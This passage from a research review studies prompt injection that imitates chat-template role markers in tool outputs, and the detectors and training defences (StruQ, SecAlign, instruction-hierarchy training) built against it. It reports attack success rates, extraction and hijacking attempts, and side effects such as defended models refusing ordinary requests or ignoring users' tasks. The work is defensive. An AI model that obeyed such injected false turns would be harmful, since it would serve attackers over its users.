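The detectors worked less well when an invented conversation used plain-text labels instead of a chat template. Only the role markers differed, so Chang and colleagues infer that the detectors react mainly to special tokens. This suggests that the detectors would recognise a format like ChatML more easily than a label like "Human:", although the team didn't compare old, foreign and native formats.

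Both detectors also made the agents worse at their work. When a detector flagged any part of a tool's output, the software removed all of it, and the agent often couldn't continue without it. The open classifier made this worse by flagging many harmless outputs. Even a small error rate can affect many tasks when an agent reads several outputs in each one. In Zhan and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, the median task on Qwen3-8B involved six pieces of untrusted text. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of such pieces independently, it would remove at least one of the six in about 26% of such tasks.

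Chang and colleagues also tried three measures that only change the prompt. They put delimiters around the tool's output, repeated the user's request after it, or warned the model not to obey instructions in tool outputs, including ones formatted as chat turns. Template attacks still succeeded more often with these measures than plain-text attacks did without them. This is a demanding comparison, and it doesn't show how much each measure reduced the success of template attacks.

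A detector that relies on role markers is also likely to flag legitimate text that contains them. If an agent has to summarise a chat log or fix a bug in a template, the detector may flag the file the agent needs.

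## Can training remove the response to an old format?

Filters and tokenizer settings change only what the model receives. A developer can also train the model to stop responding to an old marker, and this could work in two ways. The model might stop representing the text after the marker as a new turn, or it might still represent that text as a turn but no longer act on the instructions in it. Both would lower the attack success rate. The second is more fragile, because the old response could return when somebody fine-tunes the model again or when the marker appears in a situation the training didn't cover.

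Researchers have mostly measured how trained models behave, which can't show whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds new patterns on top. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to find out. Zhan and colleagues propose repeating their comparison of reserved tokens and subwords on models trained to resist injection. Both teams leave these tests to future work.

### Training refusals into other formats

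Jiang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to remove the response through training. Their *ChatBug* tests had shown that Vicuna failed to refuse about half of the harmful requests in ChatML, which is not that model's own format. They used 60% of the AdvBench requests for training and kept the rest for testing. Some training examples put a request in the wrong format, and others began the assistant's turn with the start of a harmful answer. The target response was always a standard refusal.

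The team fine-tuned Vicuna 7B with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used batches of 32 examples and made 5 or 20 passes through the data. They don't give the number of steps, but 20 passes over five versions of each of the 312 requests would take about 1,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of responses without a refusal phrase, except in the last row, which gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

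| Test | No training | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native template | 5.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| No template | 90.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| ChatML | 52.3 | 35.3 | 0.0 |
| Answer already begun, same opening for all requests | 98.5 | 26.3 | 1.9 |
| Answer already begun, opening written for the request | 90.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 6.28 | 6.15 | 6.02 |

Twenty training passes brought the ChatML rate down to zero, but the MT-Bench score fell by about 4%. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a drop from the level of Llama 2's 70B chat model to below that of the 7B model. The ChatML rate also fell much more slowly than the rate for the version without a template. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which wrong formats the training included, so ChatML may not have been among them.

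They then tried to avoid the loss by mixing in ordinary requests, and the results became erratic. In three such runs, the ChatML rate ended at 89.5%, 33.3% and 28.9%, while the MT-Bench score ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. The first run left the model much worse in ChatML than before the training. A developer who tested only the native template would have missed this, because the model refused nearly everything there.

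Even the successful run doesn't show that the model lost its response to ChatML. The model may have learned to refuse in that format because it recognises the format as a conversation. The team didn't report testing harmless requests in ChatML, so the model may also refuse everything there. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered the ChatML rate to 3.8%, so a model's behaviour in a foreign format can change a great deal without any training.

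### Ignoring instructions in the wrong place

Another approach is to train a model to follow instructions only from the part of the prompt reserved for them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined this training with software that builds the prompt. The software puts reserved tokens around the instruction, the data and the response, and deletes the written forms of those tokens from the data.

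The training starts from a base model and the Alpaca dataset, in which many examples consist of an instruction, some data and an answer. Half of the examples stay as they are. In a quarter, the team adds an instruction from another random example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, the added instruction comes after a fake reply and fake markers, so that it looks like a new turn. Examples without data also stay unchanged. The correct answer always responds only to the original instruction.

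The added instructions come from the same dataset as the real ones, so the model can't recognise them by their style and has to rely on where they appear. The team tested the method with 208 requests whose data contained an instruction to print a particular word. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, before and after the defence.

| Markers around the added instruction | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
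|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Invented labels that were not in the training data | 29 / 0 | 71 / 0 |
| Near copies of the model's own markers, most effective version | 96 / 1 | 96 / 1 |
| Exact copies of the model's own markers | 96 / 0 | 96 / 0 |

The software deletes exact copies, so the bottom row reflects the filter as well as the training. The invented labels are the best evidence about other formats. In training, the false markers used words such as "Command" and "Output" in eleven punctuation styles, including ChatML's angle brackets and vertical bars. The test labels used different words, including "Human", "Task" and "Reply", and the model still ignored them, so a developer may not need to list every old format in the training data.

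However, none of the labels came from another developer's template, and neither model had previously learned them as turn markers, so the training had no existing response to remove. An automated search for more effective text succeeded on 58% of the requests with the defended Llama model and 56% with the defended Mistral model, so the models could still mistake data for instructions.

Chen and colleagues also compared several kinds of training examples on Llama-7B, this time with plain-text markers and no filter. Their results are directly relevant to training against an old format. Usefulness is the percentage of comparisons the model won against an older OpenAI model.

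| Examples added to the training data | Usefulness (%) | Success of the strongest attack tested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 41 |
| An extra instruction in the data | 66.0 | 16 |
| An extra instruction after a false reply and false markers | 66.1 | 3 |
| Both of these | 66.0 | 0 |
| A whole request in false markers, answered with a rejection | 60.3 | 70 |

The last row shows the effect of training a model to answer that the markers are invalid when a conversation uses the wrong ones. The model became less useful, because it began to reject some normal requests, and more vulnerable to injection. A likely reason is that the rejection examples don't resemble a real attack, in which the conversation has the correct markers and the false ones appear only inside the data. A developer who wants a model to ignore an old marker should therefore put the marker in text that the model reads as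 data and train the model to carry on with the user's task.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but does not directly lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) does both. Each of its examples has an input with an injected instruction, a good answer that responds to the user, and a bad answer that responds to the injection. About 90% of the injections have no markers, and the rest use false turns from StruQ's training set.

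Let *g* be the change in the logarithm of the good answer's probability since training began, and *b* the same change for the bad answer. The error for one example is

*L* = −log σ(*β*(*g* − *b*))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. At the start, *g* and *b* are both zero and the error is 0.69. If training lowers *b* by 20 and leaves *g* unchanged, the error falls to 0.13. The model can therefore improve simply by making the bad answer less likely. On Llama-7B, the logarithm of that answer's probability averaged about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

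Hand-written injections never succeeded against the SecAlign models, even when they used false markers that were not in the training data. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest automated search for injections succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 45% against StruQ. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so a model could minimize this loss while still representing the false turn as a real one.

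*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that after SecAlign was applied to Llama 3.3 70B, the model completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model returned nothing.

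Their new version adds a separate "input" role for untrusted text and puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. The model itself writes the good and bad answers, so that training doesn't change its writing style. With these answers, varying the injections' position raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested imitation markers but combined the results with those of other attacks. They tried six kinds of injection on each of 208 requests and counted the request as a failure if any of the six worked. Two of the six used false turns with markers absent from the training data. The failure rate fell from 95.7% to 0.5%, or one request. False turns therefore worked on at most one request after the training, but the combined figure doesn't show how often they had worked before. On Llama 4 Scout, the rate fell from 87.0% to 3.4%.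 The team does not report testing that model with Llama 3's headers, which would have been a superseded format for it.

### Training a ranking of roles

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024 to handle conflicting instructions. It trains the model to follow the system message over the user's message, and the user's message over tool output. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which was reportedly trained this way, by putting injected instructions in a tool's output. The model obeyed about 1% of them, but the test used no false turn markers.

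Later methods train on harder conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the users' messages to contradict the system message, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model being trained for working out which instruction takes priority. The training covered only system and user messages. *IH-Challenge* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, on conflicts whose outcome a program can check. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, this training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In October 2026, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* reported that training on two incompatible goals helps in realistic cases, even if such conflicts rarely occur in normal use.

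None of these headline results measures the response to an old marker separately. Ranking roles by authority helps only if the model assigns the text to the right role. If an old marker makes a web page look like a system message, a model with stronger hierarchy training might obey the page more readily. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the hierarchy, yet Chang and colleagues got gpt-oss-120b to obey about half of their AgentDojo injections by imitating Harmony.

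A model may also follow the ranking at one level but not at another. *Position, Role or Label?* describes a benchmark of 37 model variants in which preferring the system message to the user's did not predict how well a model resisted conflicting instructions in tool output. Old markers usually matter most in tool output, so a test of only system and user messages could miss the problem.

### What models use instead of markers

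Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether this kind of training makes models pay more attention to roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it a system message telling it to refuse certain requests. They also added a sentence that lifted this restriction, placing it in either the system message or the user's message. A model that respects roles should give that sentence more weight when it appears in the system message.

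The original GPT-3.5 refused 74% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 100% of the time when it was in the user message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.2% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. It had apparently learned to ignore that kind of sentence wherever it appeared.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each example, the user's text could be read either as an instruction or as data for the system's task. For example, the system message might ask the model to classify the user's question as fact, opinion or hypothesis, and the model had to do that instead of answering the question. The team then tested the model on real attempts to override or extract a system message.

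The model resisted many of these attempts, but partly by relying on shortcuts. It treated familiar tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions from the system even when they came from the user. When the team swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of extraction attempts from 33% to 96%.

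The improved model used another shortcut, treating whatever came first in the prompt as the system's instruction. In one test, its success fell from 100% to below 50% when the team put general statements such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real instruction. To rule out the effect of the added words, the team then altered only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. As these numbers placed the instruction further from the start, the model again gradually stopped following it.

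Wang and colleagues then tried to make the boundary between roles clearer. One method also trained the vectors of the header markers. The other left a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If a token in the user's message would normally have position *p*, its new position is

*p*′ = *p* + *d*

where *d* is 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The tokens keep their order within each message. The table shows how often each model resisted the attack, in percent.

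| Model and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Header vectors also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B, hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The position gap helped in all four cases, though it lowered Llama's resistance to another kind of extraction, from 90% to 85%. Training the header vectors made little difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger native marker will stop the model from responding to old ones.

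These shortcuts also complicate any test of whether training has removed an old format. A model might ignore an old marker at the end of a web page only because it has learned to disregard whatever comes at the end of the data. Moving the marker to the middle, or changing the task after it, could make the model respond to it again.

### Marking the source of every token

The position gap works because it changes every token in the user's message, not just those at its edges. Instructional Segment Embedding, a design by Wu and colleagues, does this more directly. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it, the model learns one extra vector for each source: system, user and data. The software adds the right one to each token's usual vector:

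*x* = *e*<sub>token</sub> + *s*<sub>source</sub>

If a web page contains an old marker, every piece of the marker carries the data vector, and so does the instruction after it. An attacker can change the words but not the vector, as long as the software correctly tracks where the text came from. Zhan and colleagues list ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, as another design that separates the roles in the embedding layer. They also list a patented design that gives trusted and untrusted text incompatible sets of tokens.

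| Design | What changes for untrusted text | What the model still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved markers | Only the tokens at the boundary | To remember the boundary and ignore imitations |
| Position gap | The position number of every token | That text after the gap is data |
| Source vectors | The vector of every token | That text with the data vector has no authority |
| Separate token sets | The identity of every token | To read the same words in a second set of tokens |

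These designs give a model a better signal of where text came from, but they don't erase what it learned about an old format, so it could still rely on the old signal. Wang and colleagues note that source vectors did well in standard attack tests and suggest checking whether they produce real role separation. An old marker would be a good test because its meaning conflicts directly with the source vector.

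### Would the old response come back?

Brief retraining can help show whether an ability is gone or only hidden. A hidden ability usually returns faster than a model that never had it would learn it, as Jain and colleagues found with story-writing models. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a chat format.

Formats would need a stricter comparison, because chat models can learn new ones quickly. Hewitt and colleagues' model learned to answer between tags named "A" and "B" from about a thousand examples. If a treated model relearns ChatML in a few hundred steps, that speed might reflect only its general skill at reading conversations. The experimenter would have to show that the model relearns ChatML faster than it learns an invented format, and faster than a similar model never trained on ChatML learns ChatML.

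Such retraining could also happen by accident. ChatML is the native format of several model families, and plain-text labels are common in public datasets. Someone who fine-tunes a treated model on data in either format could restore its response to that format without noticing.

The way Chen and colleagues trained their models shows how much of the original can remain. Like Jiang and colleagues, they used LoRA, in which each changed weight matrix is

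*W*′ = *W* + (*α* / *r*)*BA*

*W* contains the original weights, *B* and *A* contain the trained additions, *r* sets the size of the additions, and *α* sets their strength. The team presents *α* as a control that developers can adjust, and attacks succeeded more often at lower settings. With *α* at zero, the model is exactly what it was before the training, so *W* still contains everything that produced the old response, and the defence is a correction added to it. This doesn't prove that the combined model still represents a false turn as a real one, because the correction might cancel that representation too.

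### The need to read quoted conversations

Removing the response completely could, like a filter, hinder people who work with chat logs or templates. Developers also put sample conversations with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels in their prompts to show the style they want, and a model that no longer understood these labels would mix up the speakers.

A better goal is for the model to recognise who is speaking in a quoted conversation without following that speaker's instructions. A high Userness score on a quoted user's words is then ambiguous, because the model could have mistaken them for a real request or correctly understood the transcript. A useful probe would have to distinguish a quoted user from the real one.

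The evidence so far suggests that the side effects of training a model to ignore commands in data depend heavily on the training method. Such training can make a model better at working with those commands. Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite sentences phrased as commands without carrying them out. The original Llama 3.3 70B did this correctly 19.8% of the time, and the version trained to ignore commands in data did so 78.9% of the time.

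The defended version also completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original, but only for Llama 3.3. On three other models, the share of tasks completed fell by one to two percentage points, which is small compared with SecAlign's losses on the same benchmark. But single-sentence commands are simpler than a transcript with several speakers, and the team didn't report results for transcripts.

### An experiment that could settle it

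The cleanest experiment would use invented old formats, since real ones are all over the web. The experimenters would create two, A and B, with markers of the same length and style. They would take several copies of one base model and train half as assistants in format A and half in format B, using the same conversations. They would then retrain all of these copies in a third format, the native one. They would train a few more copies in the native format throughout.

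Each format is then an old one for half of the models and an unfamiliar one for the rest. If *R*(A, B) is the attack success rate with A's markers on models that began with B, the effect of memory is

*M* = ½[*R*(A, A) − *R*(B, A) + *R*(B, B) − *R*(A, B)]

Suppose models that began with A obey 30% of instructions in A's markers and 12% in B's, while models that began with B obey 28% in B's and 14% in A's. Then *M* is ½(18 + 14), or 16 percentage points. Any advantage one format has from looking more like a real turn cancels out. With 1,000 test cases for each rate and success rates near 10%, the sampling error would be about one point. Differences between training runs could be larger, so each group would need several models.

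The experimenters would next apply the removal training. For some models, the training examples would have the model's old markers inside the data, as in StruQ. For the others, the data would contain only unrelated false markers. If the second group also stopped responding to its old format, a developer could remove the response without knowing which formats a model had learned.

After the training, the experimenters would mainly measure behaviour, probe readings and relearning speed. For behaviour, they would recalculate *M* with the markers in different positions and both as reserved tokens and as subwords. For the probes, they would put neutral text after each format's markers and apply the same formula to Userness. They would have to fit a new probe for each model, because the training might change how the model represents roles. Probe scores can also be imprecise. In *Are You Reading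 the Right Thing?* (2026), a role probe used to detect injections had AUROC scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test relearning, researchers would briefly train the models in the old format again and count the steps until the format worked as well as it did before the removal training. The table compares the old format with the unfamiliar one after the removal training.

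| Does the model obey it more? | Does the probe respond to it more? | Does the model relearn it faster? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The removal failed |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model still represents the marker as a turn but doesn't act on it |
| No | No | Yes | The training hid the old format in a way the probe can't detect |
| No | No | No | The model has lost its specific memory of the format |

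Even the last result would not mean that a model was safe, because it might still obey both formats equally often through general reading skill. The experimenters would therefore report the success rate for each format. They would also ask the models who said what in quoted conversations, to check that the training had not damaged their ability to read such conversations.

The removal stage would take little compute. Chen and colleagues trained their defended 8B model in under half an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They also published its weights, which makes a simpler test possible now. The model is based on Llama 3.1, and Meta's earlier Llama 2 used different instruction tags. Anyone could compare how the model responds to the Llama 2 tags and to invented ones, before and after the defensive training. This would show whether the defence removes any stronger response to the Llama 2 tags.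 Without matched models, it couldn't show whether that response came from Meta's earlier training or from public text.
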